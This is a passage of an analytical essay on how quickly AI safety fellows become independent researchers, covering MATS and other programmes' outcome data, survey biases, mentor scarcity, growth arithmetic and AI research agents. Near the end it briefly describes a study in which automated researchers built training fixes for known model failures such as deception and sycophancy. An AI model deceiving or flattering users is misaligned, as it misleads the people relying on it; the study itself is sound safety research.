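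Looking alumni up works better than waiting for them to answer a survey. After the 2024 survey, MATS said it was separately researching where each of its alumni had gone, since this information is usually public. The 80% figure may come from that work, though neither recruitment notice gives its source. A public profile can show where someone works, but rarely who chose their research question.

### Why publication rates by cohort aren't a timeline

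The 2025 survey may not show how long alumni take to publish. Its respondents came from different MATS cohorts, so comparing publication rates by cohort age means comparing different people, not following the same people over time.

A breakdown of the survey appears in a collection of 31 analyses, generated in May 2026 from MATS's application records, mentor ratings and alumni data. The figure of 2,203 applications cited earlier comes from the same collection, which names no author or publisher. Its writer evidently had access to MATS's internal data and made recommendations for the next round of selection, so it probably came from MATS or someone working for it, but MATS may not endorse every number.

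The breakdown by latest cohort covers 106 of the 123 people who replied. The ".1" cohorts are extensions, so 7.0 contains people who did only the seventh main programme and 7.1 contains people who continued. The share who reported a publication was 70% for 7.0, 75% for 7.1, 40% for 8.0 and 33% for 8.1.

Most of these groups are small. The 70% for cohort 7.0 is seven people out of ten, and the 40% for 8.0 is six out of 15. Even if each group were a random sample of its cohort, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 40% to 89% for 7.0 and from about 20% to 64% for 8.0. They aren't random samples, since people chose whether to reply. The analysis also treats a blank answer as a "no", which lowers the rates.

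The employment figures from the MATS alumni survey are best ignored until someone explains the conflicts in its results. The table gives alumni from cohort 8.1 a 94% chance of working at an AI safety organisation and a 100% chance of working at a frontier lab, one of the companies building the most advanced models. These figures can't both describe one main job per person. A summary below the table gives the share at safety organisations as 50–80% or more, although every cohort in the table is at 83% or above. According to the summary, alumni credit MATS's connections and its value on a résumé more often than the skills they gained, but the most common answer was increased research or technical skill, which 32 people chose.

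Another analysis in the collection, *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, covers far more people and uses a record of fellows' papers, so it doesn't depend on who answers a survey. The last column below combines the fellows who stopped after the main programme with those who continued to an extension.

| MATS programme | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension | Published, both groups |
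|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| 6th | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7th | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8th | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| 9th | 12 of 87 (14%) | – | 12 of 87 (14%) |

Fellows from the ninth programme had had about six months to publish, and those from the sixth about two years, which probably explains most of the difference between their publication rates of 14% and 76%. But the rate falls to 65% for the fifth programme, whose fellows had had the longest. The share of a fixed group that has published can't fall over time, so something other than time must also differ between the rows.

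Each row contains different people, who worked with different mentors on different subjects. The rows also differ in what people did next. MATS required mentor endorsements and good research plans for the 2024 extension, so fellows who were already close to a paper were probably more likely to get in. They then had several more months to finish it. Extension fellows' higher publication rates therefore reflect selection as well as extra time.

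Anyone who returns for a later programme moves to that programme's row. If a fellow from the fifth programme came back for the seventh and then published, the paper would count towards the seventh. The table also shows only whether each fellow had published by the date of the count, so someone who published after three months looks the same as someone who took two years.

A proper estimate of how long fellows take to publish needs the date of each fellow's first paper and, for those who haven't published, the length of time they have been followed. Suppose ten fellows start, and three publish in their first year. Of the other seven, two started only a year ago, so their second-year results aren't known yet. Two of the remaining five publish in their second year. The chance of not publishing in the first year is 7/10, and the chance of still not publishing in the second is 3/5. Multiplying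 them gives 42%, so an estimated 58% publish within two years. Counting the five published fellows out of ten would give only 50%, because it would treat the two newest as if they had gone two years without publishing. The same method would work for independence if anyone recorded when each fellow became independent.

### What other programmes report

Other fellowships publish much less data about their alumni, and mostly in their advertising. Anthropic's fellowship, one of the larger ones, has had more than 200 participants since early 2025. Anthropic reports that over 65% have published work from their fellowship. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined Anthropic to work full time on AI safety.

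Anthropic originally wanted every fellow to produce a research paper as first or joint first author within six months. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, more than 80% of the first cohort produced papers. The lower overall rate doesn't necessarily mean that later fellows did worse, since some may have finished too recently to publish, and a fellow can produce a paper without publishing it.

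The hiring figure is stronger evidence of ability than most, because Anthropic had watched these people work for months before employing them. But Anthropic may have hired them to carry out other people's projects. It also chose them as fellows, and probably looked for people it would want to employ.

Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, runs Astra. Its *Astra Fellowship* reports that over 80% of the first cohort now work full time in AI safety. That cohort took part in early 2024, and Constellation was still using its results to recruit in 2026 without giving figures for later fellows. A forum post advertising the programme describes the 80% as people who "landed" full-time roles afterwards. Someone who found a job and left the field a year later would count under the second description but not the first.

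LASR Labs, which runs a 13-week programme in London, says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. It gave the same figure earlier in 2026 and in an older call for applications, even though it had trained more people in between. The rate may have stayed at about 90%, or LASR Labs may not have updated the figure. It doesn't say how many alumni it counted or how long after the programme it checked.

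LASR's papers also show why publication rates vary between programmes. Its participants work in teams of three or four towards one paper, so a single accepted paper can give four people a publication. Half of its spring 2025 papers were accepted at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, but acceptance doesn't show which team members could have planned the work alone.

ARENA, the bootcamp, publishes more detail about what happens during its courses. At the end of its May–June 2026 course, six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came directly from being at ARENA or in its shared London office. Thirteen more were applying or planned to apply, and one intended to work in a related field.

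Earlier courses had similar results. Four of the 33 people on ARENA's fourth course moved straight into safety roles, and 24 more were looking for them. At the end of the sixth course, ARENA counted four people with confirmed offers and 23 who were applying or planning to apply, though some people were in both groups. After the seventh, which ended in February 2026, ARENA reported 24 applying or planning to apply. These figures date from the last days of each course, so they don't show how many people eventually found work.

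Some programmes give examples of success without saying how common that success is. SPAR, which runs part-time research projects with mentors, lists conference papers, jobs and lasting collaborations among its past participants' achievements. SPAR does say in *Research program for AI risks* that most of its projects result in papers. Pivotal lists employers that have hired some of its 129 alumni, and ERA's *Alumni outcomes* includes testimonials from some of its more than 200 fellows. OpenAI's fellowship has no alumni yet, since its first cohort began in September 2026.

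| Programme | Jobs | Research output | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programmes | 49% working or interning on alignment or control, 29% independent | 68% published | Early to mid 2024 |
| MATS, 2024 extension | 61% full time on AI safety | About 75% published something | Jobs: 5 months after the extension |
| MATS, pre-2025 graduates | 80% in AI safety or security | – | By early 2026 |
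| Anthropic | Over 35% joined Anthropic's safety work | Over 65% published | Late 2026, at varying times after the fellowship |
| Constellation, first Astra cohort | Over 80% full time in AI safety | – | Not stated |
| LASR Labs | 90% in AI safety or security | Half of spring 2025 papers accepted at NeurIPS | Not stated |
| ARENA, eighth course | 6 of 26 had confirmed jobs | – | Last day of the course |

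The table's figures don't show which programme is better, because LASR's 90% and ARENA's 6 of 26 describe people at different times, and LASR runs a research programme while ARENA teaches skills. Employment rates also depend on whom a programme admits. One that accepted only people with job offers could report a 100% rate even if the training had no effect.

### Fellows who take a second fellowship

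Many surveys count a person who finishes one fellowship and joins another as a success. To find out how often this happens, Christopher Clay checked 647 online profiles of people from nine research and policy fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* He found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. Of all the fellows, 12.4% had done one beforehand and 11.1% afterwards, including a few who had done both.

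The order in which people did fellowships varied between programmes. Among 218 people from MATS, 15.1% had done another fellowship before it and 6.9% did one after. For ERA, the figures were 9.5% before and 20.2% after. ERA may therefore be an earlier stage of training for some people, even though it is very competitive.

A fellowship provides money and a mentor for a few months, and some people need six months of both, so repeating one isn't necessarily a sign that training has failed. But a second fellowship usually means more time under supervision, and a survey that measures the training lag from the start of the second fellowship misses the first.

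Clay's 11.1% probably slightly underestimates how many fellows will eventually return, because his profiles included people who were still on their first fellowship. He also found only people who had listed a fellowship on LinkedIn, which could bias the results either way. People who leave the field may be less likely to list it, while people with established careers may not bother.

Clay also made a quick estimate of the share of fellows still in AI safety, which was similar to MATS's. He estimated that about 4.5% were in non-safety roles at frontier AI companies. He collected the information with AI tools, used his own judgement to decide what counted as safety work, and warned readers to treat the results as rough. They are still useful because they come from someone outside the programmes.

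### A job or a paper isn't independence

Few of the figures above show whether alumni can run good projects on their own, since people can hold safety jobs and publish papers while someone else chooses the questions. Mentors' opinions are better evidence, but the published ratings measure something slightly different. In winter 2023–24, MATS mentors evaluated 56 fellows and thought that within a year 77% could write a first-author paper at a top conference, 41% could get an offer from an AI company's safety team and 16% could found a new safety research organisation. Founding an organisation is the closest of these to setting a research agenda, but it also takes fundraising and management, which many independent researchers could not do.

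These were judgements about what fellows could achieve, so they are hard to compare with later results. The record of papers contains 51 people whose latest MATS programme was this one, and 65% of them had published something by about two years later. A fellow who could have written a conference paper may have taken a job that left no time for it, or done work that the employer kept private.

Fellows at MATS write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers score it. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that these scores had little to do with mentors' ratings, even though a plan seems like a more direct test because it shows how well someone can choose and scope a project. The correlation was 0.23 in the seventh cohort, 0.11 in the eighth and 0.06 in the ninth, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The correlation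 between plan scores and having published was between −0.03 and 0.08.

There are several possible reasons. Reviewers may care about how a project would reduce risks from AI, while mentors care about how well a fellow carries it out. A good plan can fail, and a fellow may write a good plan with a lot of help. Whatever the reason, a programme can't simply use these scores to measure independence.

LASR Labs gives participants a week to compare possible projects before they join a team, and warns that learning which projects are promising "often takes many years". A high employment rate at the end of a 13-week programme is compatible with that warning, because employers also need people who can do good research under supervision.

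### Would the same people have succeeded anyway?

Programmes try to choose people who will do well. If they succeed, their alumni would have done better than average even without the programme. An 80% employment rate among alumni could mean that a fellowship helped a lot or that it picked people who were about to find jobs anyway.

Some fellows were already doing alignment research. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would have done without the programme, 24% chose alignment research without a mentor and 13% chose alignment research with one. If each person gave one answer, as the question asked, 37% expected to be doing alignment research anyway. MATS might still have made them better at it or saved them months, but it can't take full credit for all of their later jobs and papers.

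The application data also point to selection. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that, in the eighth and ninth cohorts, an applicant's score for past publications contributed most to predicting whether they published after the programme. People who had published before tended to publish again, and would probably have done so to some extent without MATS.

ARENA's six confirmed jobs are an even clearer case, since the course can't have caused offers that came before it. It may have prepared those people to do the jobs better. A report that gave only the number employed four months later would not have shown that the offers came first.

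Programmes usually deal with this problem by asking participants to imagine what would have happened without the programme. ARENA participants estimated that learning the course material on their own would have taken 9.6 weeks on average, compared with five weeks on the course. One said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to learn it at all. Participants in TARA, a course with weekly sessions based on ARENA's curriculum, gave themselves an average 41.8% chance of finishing that curriculum on their own, according to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*.

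Participants' answers are useful because they know things about their motivation that an employment record doesn't show. But people are poor at judging what they would have done otherwise. Someone who has just enjoyed a free five-week course with friends may overestimate its effect on them. A fellow who now has a good job may underestimate how much the fellowship helped, because success can make earlier help seem unnecessary.

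*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes, found that none had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. Those that discussed what would have happened without the programme relied on participants' own estimates. The audit puts total spending on such programmes at $70 million or more. It also notes that most are small and that the people running them have little time and no training in evaluation, so the lack of studies doesn't necessarily mean they are hiding bad results.

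An outside evaluator still needs information about similar people who didn't take part in the programme. AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned Holton and Yagudin to evaluate their programme. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, the resulting report, discloses that Yagudin was a former participant and that the organisers could comment before publication. Holton carried out the investigation independently, but AI Safety Camp was among the 17 programmes without a published comparison group.

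### What a better study would record

A good study of training time would measure from the date each person entered alignment research, not the date a programme accepted them. It would record when they began and finished the first useful project they chose themselves, and when they first led a project for other people. For each project, the researcher and a colleague could separately say who proposed the question, who set its limits and who decided whether to continue. If they disagreed, an experienced researcher who didn't know which programme the person had attended could decide.

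The study would collect the same dates from people who nearly got in. MATS made offers to about 120 people for its summer 2026 programme and put about 63 more on a waiting list. The waitlisted applicants would make a much fairer comparison than ordinary software engineers or graduate students, because MATS had considered them good enough to be possible fellows.

People on the waiting list wouldn't be a perfect comparison group for fellows, since mentors presumably ranked the strongest applicants first. But information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort, so some people on the waiting list would probably have done better than some who got in. A programme could strengthen the comparison by choosing at random among the applicants it found hardest to tell apart.

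There are other useful comparison groups. Eight of the 35 people ARENA selected for its eighth course couldn't attend for personal reasons. They had passed the same selection as the participants. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* also mentions applicants whom programmes turn down for bureaucratic or logistical reasons unrelated to talent. Visa problems or a change in personal circumstances could still slow someone's career, so the study would need to record these too.

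One cohort would be too small to give a precise estimate. With 120 fellows and 63 people from the waiting list, and about half of each group independent after two years, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 15 percentage points. Combining three cohorts of the same size would reduce it to about nine points. The combined data would be enough to detect a large benefit but could easily miss a small one.

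High response rates would matter more than a long questionnaire. The study could pay everyone, including people who had left the field, for a short interview every six months, so they wouldn't have to remember dates from years before. At $100 per interview, covering all 183 people would cost $36,600 a year, about 0.05% of the $70 million that the audit estimates funders have spent on these programmes.

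Some near-miss applicants would get into Pivotal, ERA or another fellowship a few months later, and the study would have to record this. If many did, the study would measure the benefit of attending MATS over the next-best programme, which could be close to zero even if either programme saved people a year.

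## How the supply of mentors and research leads limits training

Most people who finish a fellowship still need someone experienced to supervise their work. The timelines above assume that they find a supervisor immediately and work under that person for 12 months. John Teichman, who conducted MATS's 23 interviews with employers and funders in late 2025, concluded that technical organisations are short of people who can supervise them.

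### Why employers avoid people who need supervision

According to the interviews, a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers. More funding can pay for more juniors, but it doesn't give the senior researcher more time. Organisations therefore hire people who need very little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set an agenda and contribute immediately. The juniors they reject miss the long series of supervised projects through which people learn to choose and scope their own.

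When supervisors are limited, slow training delays the people waiting for a place as well as those who already have one. Suppose a team has four senior researchers who can each supervise two juniors, and a junior takes two years to become independent. Half of the team's eight junior places come free each year, so it can take on only four new people a year, even if it has money for more. If juniors became independent in one year, it could take on eight.

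When supervision is scarce, a bad hire also does more harm, because a senior researcher can't get back the months spent on someone who doesn't work out. This is why employers rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust, and why they complain that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to show who can work independently.

Employers suggested several remedies. Some wanted to watch candidates for longer, in realistic conditions, before hiring them. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many people but would produce less research. These requests conflict because they are meant to assess different qualities. Four weeks may be enough to see whether someone fits a particular team, but it takes much longer to assess their judgement about projects.

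Employers also wanted each fellow to leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. They learn little from ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A standard form would take little effort, though a mentor who likes a fellow could inflate those ratings too. For technical roles, employers suggested letting fellows work in large shared codebases to practise coordinating with other engineers.

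Teichman describes his report as a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study. The report doesn't include counts of how many interviewees held each view or estimates of how many juniors one person can supervise. MATS chose which organisations to approach, and it has a stake in the findings because it trains junior researchers. According to the interviews, some larger organisations clearly had the capacity to grow but couldn't because of internal rules on headcount.

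Job adverts are consistent with what employers said. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), a small web project, counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026, excluding the frontier labs. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, meaning that the title included a word like "intern" or "junior", or that the role required at most two years' experience. Another 46% had explicitly senior titles. But the adverts don't show why employers want senior people, and an organisation with plenty of supervisors might still prefer experienced applicants.

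### More would-be mentors than places

Applications to mentor at MATS seem to contradict what the employers said. For the winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people applied. Each said how many fellows they expected to accept on average, and the total was 223, while MATS planned to take about 80. For the next round, in summer 2025, 115 people applied.

MATS accepted 38 mentors for the winter programme. It asked 12 advisers from research nonprofits, AI companies, policy think tanks and funders to rate the applicants out of ten. It generally accepted anyone who averaged seven or more, then chose some applicants between five and seven to broaden the range of research. Some of the 87 applicants may therefore not have been good enough. But MATS set the cut-offs partly to reach its target number of fellows, so with more places for fellows it would probably have accepted more mentors.

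The surplus was smaller than it appears from the totals, and it varied by subject. MATS accepted only 7 of the 24 mentor applicants in interpretability but 11 of the 18 in oversight and control. Some accepted mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them. MATS gave the spare places to other mentors and went to its waiting list, but still ended up with 77 fellows instead of 80.

Competition among mentors has since increased. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, reports that applications from mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year and applications from fellows 1.8-fold. Kidd adds in the comments that MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 but 27% of those who applied for winter 2026.

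The number of working researchers was growing by only 25% a year. At these rates, it would double in about three years, while applications to mentor would double in under 11 months. Kidd doesn't show the data behind the rates and describes his post as "hot takes" with less support than he would like. If they are even roughly right, something other than a lack of volunteers to mentor is limiting growth in the number of working researchers.

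### Ten weeks of mentoring and years of management

The employers and the application figures can both be right, because a fellow requires much less from a senior researcher than a new employee does. At MATS, mentors by default meet each fellow for 30 minutes a week and discuss only the research, according to *What I like about MATS and research management*, a post by a member of its London staff. That is five hours per fellow over ten weeks, so a mentor with two fellows spends ten hours in meetings, plus any time reading drafts and answering messages.

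Employing a new researcher is a much larger commitment than mentoring a fellow. Assuming the researcher needs two hours of a senior colleague's time each week for a year, the total is about 100 hours, or 20 times as much as a fellow gets in meetings. Even one hour a week would be ten times as much. The employer also has to pay a salary and can't expect the arrangement to end after ten weeks. A senior researcher could therefore reasonably volunteer to mentor two fellows but refuse to manage one more employee.

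Long-term managers look scarcer than short-term mentors. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team called managers its most important hire and said it expected management capacity to limit its growth. The passage is quoted in the comments on *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, the MATS report by yams and colleagues. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, BlueDot's research also found a need for senior people who could mentor others.

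80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys of employers, one its own and one by a grantmaker. In both, organisations had most trouble filling senior management and operations jobs, such as chief operating officer and chief of staff. Most people in these jobs don't supervise research, but a shortage of them can still limit training, because research leads who have to handle recruitment and budgets have less time for juniors. The surveys are still better evidence that organisations lack people to run them than that they lack people to teach research.

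A lack of funded places limits some programmes. MATS said it had more prospective mentors than it could support when it selected them for winter 2024–25. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found, based on its author's unpublished research, that many research fellowships accept fewer people than they have capacity for. Funding more places would not help programmes that already leave some empty. 80,000 Hours says some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on the risks from advanced AI in the coming years, so money may also become easier to find.

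Agenda-setters may be the scarcest, but there is less evidence for this. Teichman suggests that producing more of them could be more valuable than producing people to work on existing agendas, even though employers mostly want the latter. Kidd argues that the field has enough good ideas to use more people, and lists AI control, interpretability and several other areas that he thinks could absorb them. Counting vacancies won't settle this disagreement, because it is partly about which ideas are good.

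Fellowships may also give people little practice at finding new directions. A MATS mentor commenting on *AI safety undervalues founders* recalls spending a three-month internship in 2017 "basically sitting around and thinking about AI safety" and producing only some blog posts. The mentor believes this encouraged deeper thinking later. Fellows now have a strong incentive to produce something employers can easily judge, so for a recent cohort the mentor chose people who seemed happy to think for the whole programme. An applicant with no technical background replied that it had been very hard to find a mentor who offered that.

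Much of the evidence for these shortages comes from the same people and may largely reflect the view of one organisation, MATS. Kidd provided direction and editorial support for Teichman's study, and 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) reports a conversation with Kidd, though it says other leaders agree. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says its conclusions on research talent rely heavily on Kidd and MATS.

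### How fast the number of research leads can grow

If trained people eventually train others, the supply of research leads can grow without outside help. The following example illustrates this with assumed inputs.

Suppose a field has 100 research leads. Each trains three people over three years, and 20% of those people become leads themselves. If nobody leaves, the 300 trainees add 60 leads, bringing the total to 160. At that rate, the number of leads grows 1.6-fold every three years and doubles in about 4.4 years (3 × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.6). If the same training took 18 months, the number would double in about 2.2 years.

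| Assumption changed | Growth per period | Length of period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6-fold | 3 years | 4.4 years |
| Training takes half as long | 1.6-fold | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| Training takes a year longer | 1.6-fold | 4 years | 5.9 years |
| 10% of trainees become leads | 1.3-fold | 3 years | 7.9 years |
| 40% of trainees become leads | 2.2-fold | 3 years | 2.6 years |
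| 20% of existing leads leave each period | 1.4-fold | 3 years | 6.2 years |

Halving the training time has this much effect only if each person also needs less of the lead's time, so that each lead still trains three people in the shorter period, or twice as many per year. A lead could do this by supervising three people at a time and replacing them as soon as they finish. But if faster training means more intensive teaching, a lead might still train only one person a year. Each lead would then train 1.5 people in 18 months, and the doubling time would fall only from 4.4 years to about 4.0.

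In the basic example, someone who starts in October 2026 becomes a lead in October 2029 at the earliest, or in April 2028 if training takes half as long. Any new leads before then must come from people already in training or from outside the field. Three years is quick for a beginner. The undergraduate in the earlier timelines needed 30 months to become independent, which would leave her only six months to start leading others.

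In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd discusses growing the field 10- to 100-fold in eight years. Over that period, the number of leads in the basic example grows about 3.5-fold, or about 12-fold if training takes half the time. If each lead can direct only a limited number of people, the basic example falls well short of even 10-fold growth, so the field would need to train people differently or recruit leads from elsewhere.

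### Ways round the limit

Research managers can help each lead train more people. At MATS, they work with fellows on almost everything except the research itself, including goals, conflicts, career plans and sleep. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* describes a typical post in which one research manager covers five groups, with 15 to 20 trainees in total. 80,000 Hours says project managers and executive coaches can do this work very well. If research managers allowed each lead in the example to train four people instead of three, the doubling time would fall to about 3.5 years.

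A research manager can make sure that a fellow brings a clear question to the weekly meeting, but may not know whether the fellow should abandon the project. The research lead still has to make that judgement, which is the skill that takes longest to learn. A commenter on Kidd's post thinks MATS's biggest problem is that almost none of its staff are great researchers, and that this makes the programme harder to steer. Kidd responded to criticism of MATS's standards by saying that fellows' technical scores, mentor ratings and job placements had consistently improved.

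Research managers are also hard to find, because people who care about AI risk usually want to do the research themselves. The post about contract work encourages them to consider managing. Its author, who managed six groups on a fellowship, argues that a researcher can learn more about how projects succeed and fail by managing five groups for three months than by joining one. Working on five projects as a researcher would take over a year. Managing could prepare someone to lead a team, but their own research stalls in the meantime. The author advises getting a first-author paper before trying it.

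Peers can supply some of the feedback that mentors have no time for. Kidd (2023) wrote in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* that fellows had far more contact with one another than with their mentors. Fellows with the same mentor generally shared an office, but MATS tried to mix them with other groups in housing and discussions so that they would meet people who disagreed. MATS told fellows to learn how their mentors thought but not to defer to them. In the memo *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd (2023) also recommended an exercise in which one person proposes a plan and another tries to break it.

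Peer feedback takes hardly any of a mentor's time, but beginners tend to have the same blind spots. A peer can find a bug or a gap in an argument within an hour. Judging whether a question deserves six months of work is much harder for someone who has never spent that long on the wrong question. Peer feedback is therefore likely to speed up the early parts of training more than the development of research taste.

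Experienced people from other fields could become research leads much sooner than beginners could. In the growth example, adding ten outside leads to the original 100 would put the field about seven months ahead, and repeating this every few years would save more time. 80,000 Hours thinks someone who has managed and grown a team of at least 30 could make a big difference at a top organisation, even without much direct experience of AI. Such managers would mostly relieve research leads of other duties. Only people with a research background could soon take over supervision, and even the machine-learning PhD graduate in the earlier timelines took 10 to 16 months to become independent in alignment.

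According to 80,000 Hours, experienced applicants are also often rejected early because they don't know enough about AI safety or the employer's priorities. Senior staff may have to decide how much risk an organisation should take or which projects to cut, and ordinary business experience doesn't always prepare them for that. New hires could learn on the job, but busy staff hesitate to spend time teaching them. So the shortage of supervisors can keep out people who could later supervise others. Many experienced applicants also have families and demanding jobs, so they can spare a few hours to learn about the field but not several weeks.

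Longer placements more directly address the problem employers raised. In 2023, Kidd said MATS had a four-month extension because promising researchers are hard to recognise in two months. Extensions now last six or 12 months, and MATS accepted 75% of fellows into a six-month extension after one recent programme. The extra time lets a fellow finish one project and begin another with less help, so an observer can see what the fellow chooses to work on.

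A 12-month place could instead serve about five ten-week fellows in turn, so longer placements increase the supply of leads only if they raise the number of trainees multiplied by the share who become leads. Suppose longer training raised that share from 20% to 30%, but each lead could train only two people per period instead of three. Each lead would still produce 0.6 new leads per period, so the number of leads would grow no faster.

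### Would more research leads speed up the work?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has argued that alignment researchers "don't seem to stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. In his view, a newcomer with the vision to make real progress usually starts a new research direction, which does little to speed up the people already there. If so, doubling the number of research leads might double the number of directions without any of them finishing sooner.

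Kidd's memo on parallel research offers an answer to Soares, though it doesn't mention him. Kidd wants more directions at once because the existing teams may not have enough time, and because approaches that would fail for different reasons make a safer portfolio. If each approach independently has a 5% chance of working, 10 approaches give a 40% chance that at least one works, and 20 give a 64% chance, though no single approach finishes any sooner. The benefit shrinks if many of the approaches depend on the same mistaken assumption.

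In the memo, Kidd also distinguishes a shortage of contributors, which slows each existing line of work, from a shortage of leads, which limits how many lines can run at the same time. He says the arrival of a researcher named Vivek allowed MIRI to hire five people at once after a long hiring freeze. He also says that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, shrank partly because it couldn't train or hire more research managers. He chose both anecdotes to support his case, but they suggest that organisations can add more researchers when there is someone for them to work under.

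People working under a lead may still work on the wrong problem. A sceptic commenting on *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the benefits of recruiting others are easy to overestimate, because recruits tend to drift from the real problem to an easier one that doesn't matter. The sceptic accuses MATS of replacing nearly all its mentors on the hard technical problems with mentors working on easy ones. Kidd replies that the complaint concerns two mentors, and that a committee including experts in their field informed the decision.

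Another commenter helped recruit for MIRI through workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's clearest effect on any participant was to get someone interested in AI safety who hadn't been before. A few months later, that participant left their job to work on making AI more capable at OpenAI. Such cases may be rare among MATS alumni, since Kidd estimates that only about 2% of them do capabilities work at frontier labs.

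How much adding researchers speeds up a project probably depends on the work. A lead with 20 experiments to run can divide them among four people and get the results much sooner, provided there is time to read them. Theorists may need a single insight before the next question makes sense, and that insight can't be divided among four people. They can each look for it in a different place, though, and Kidd's argument for a portfolio applies to them as well.

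## How AI research tools change the time to independence

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long, multi-step tasks, can now write the code for experiments, start them and fix most of what breaks. A research lead with 20 experiments to run may therefore no longer need four people to run them. Newcomers can get a first result sooner, but it has to be better to be worth anything, because anyone with the same tools can produce an ordinary one. Newcomers may also develop judgement faster or slower than before, depending on how they use the tools.

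### How much research AI can already do

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to work on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then shared the result with the other four to build on.

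The score measured how much a method closed the gap between the untrained model's results and perfect results on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored above zero only if it improved the model's results on all of them. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 40% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would score 20%. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

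For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents beat the best human idea for each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

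The comparison is skewed in the agents' favor. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably helped. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison either. But the difference in cost is large. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, plus the cost of chips, compared with $1,200 for a human's eight hours.

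In another test, 30 runs that began from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This result is discouraging for newcomers who hope to contribute new ways of fixing well-understood failures. It is weaker evidence about research taste in general, because people had already chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the side effects to look for.

The same model did much worse on open questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the kind it was built to handle. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model credit and a separate budget for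 chips. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small or poorly chosen tests, and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. One had planned to explore for 36 to 48 hours but stopped after five. AI reviewers criticised the drafts for many of the same faults the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

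Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. When they repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same problems appeared, though newer models may do better. The contrast with Chen's results is informative because both studies used Opus 4.8, which did well when a computer could score each attempt but badly when it had to decide what would count as a good answer.

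OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's own measurements, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output.

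Newcomers can benefit from this kind of help long before AI can plan research. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. A fellow who gets 30 minutes a week with a mentor could likewise have an agent fix the code and spend the whole meeting on what to try next. Cost may limit access, though. The median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, or about $12,000 over 20 working days, which few self-funded beginners could afford.

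### A higher standard for newcomers

The employers and funders MATS interviewed in late 2025 said senior engineers get far more out of AI tools than junior ones. An experienced engineer notices when AI-written code is badly designed and tells the agent how to correct it. Junior engineers often accept the code as it is, and someone has to rewrite it later.

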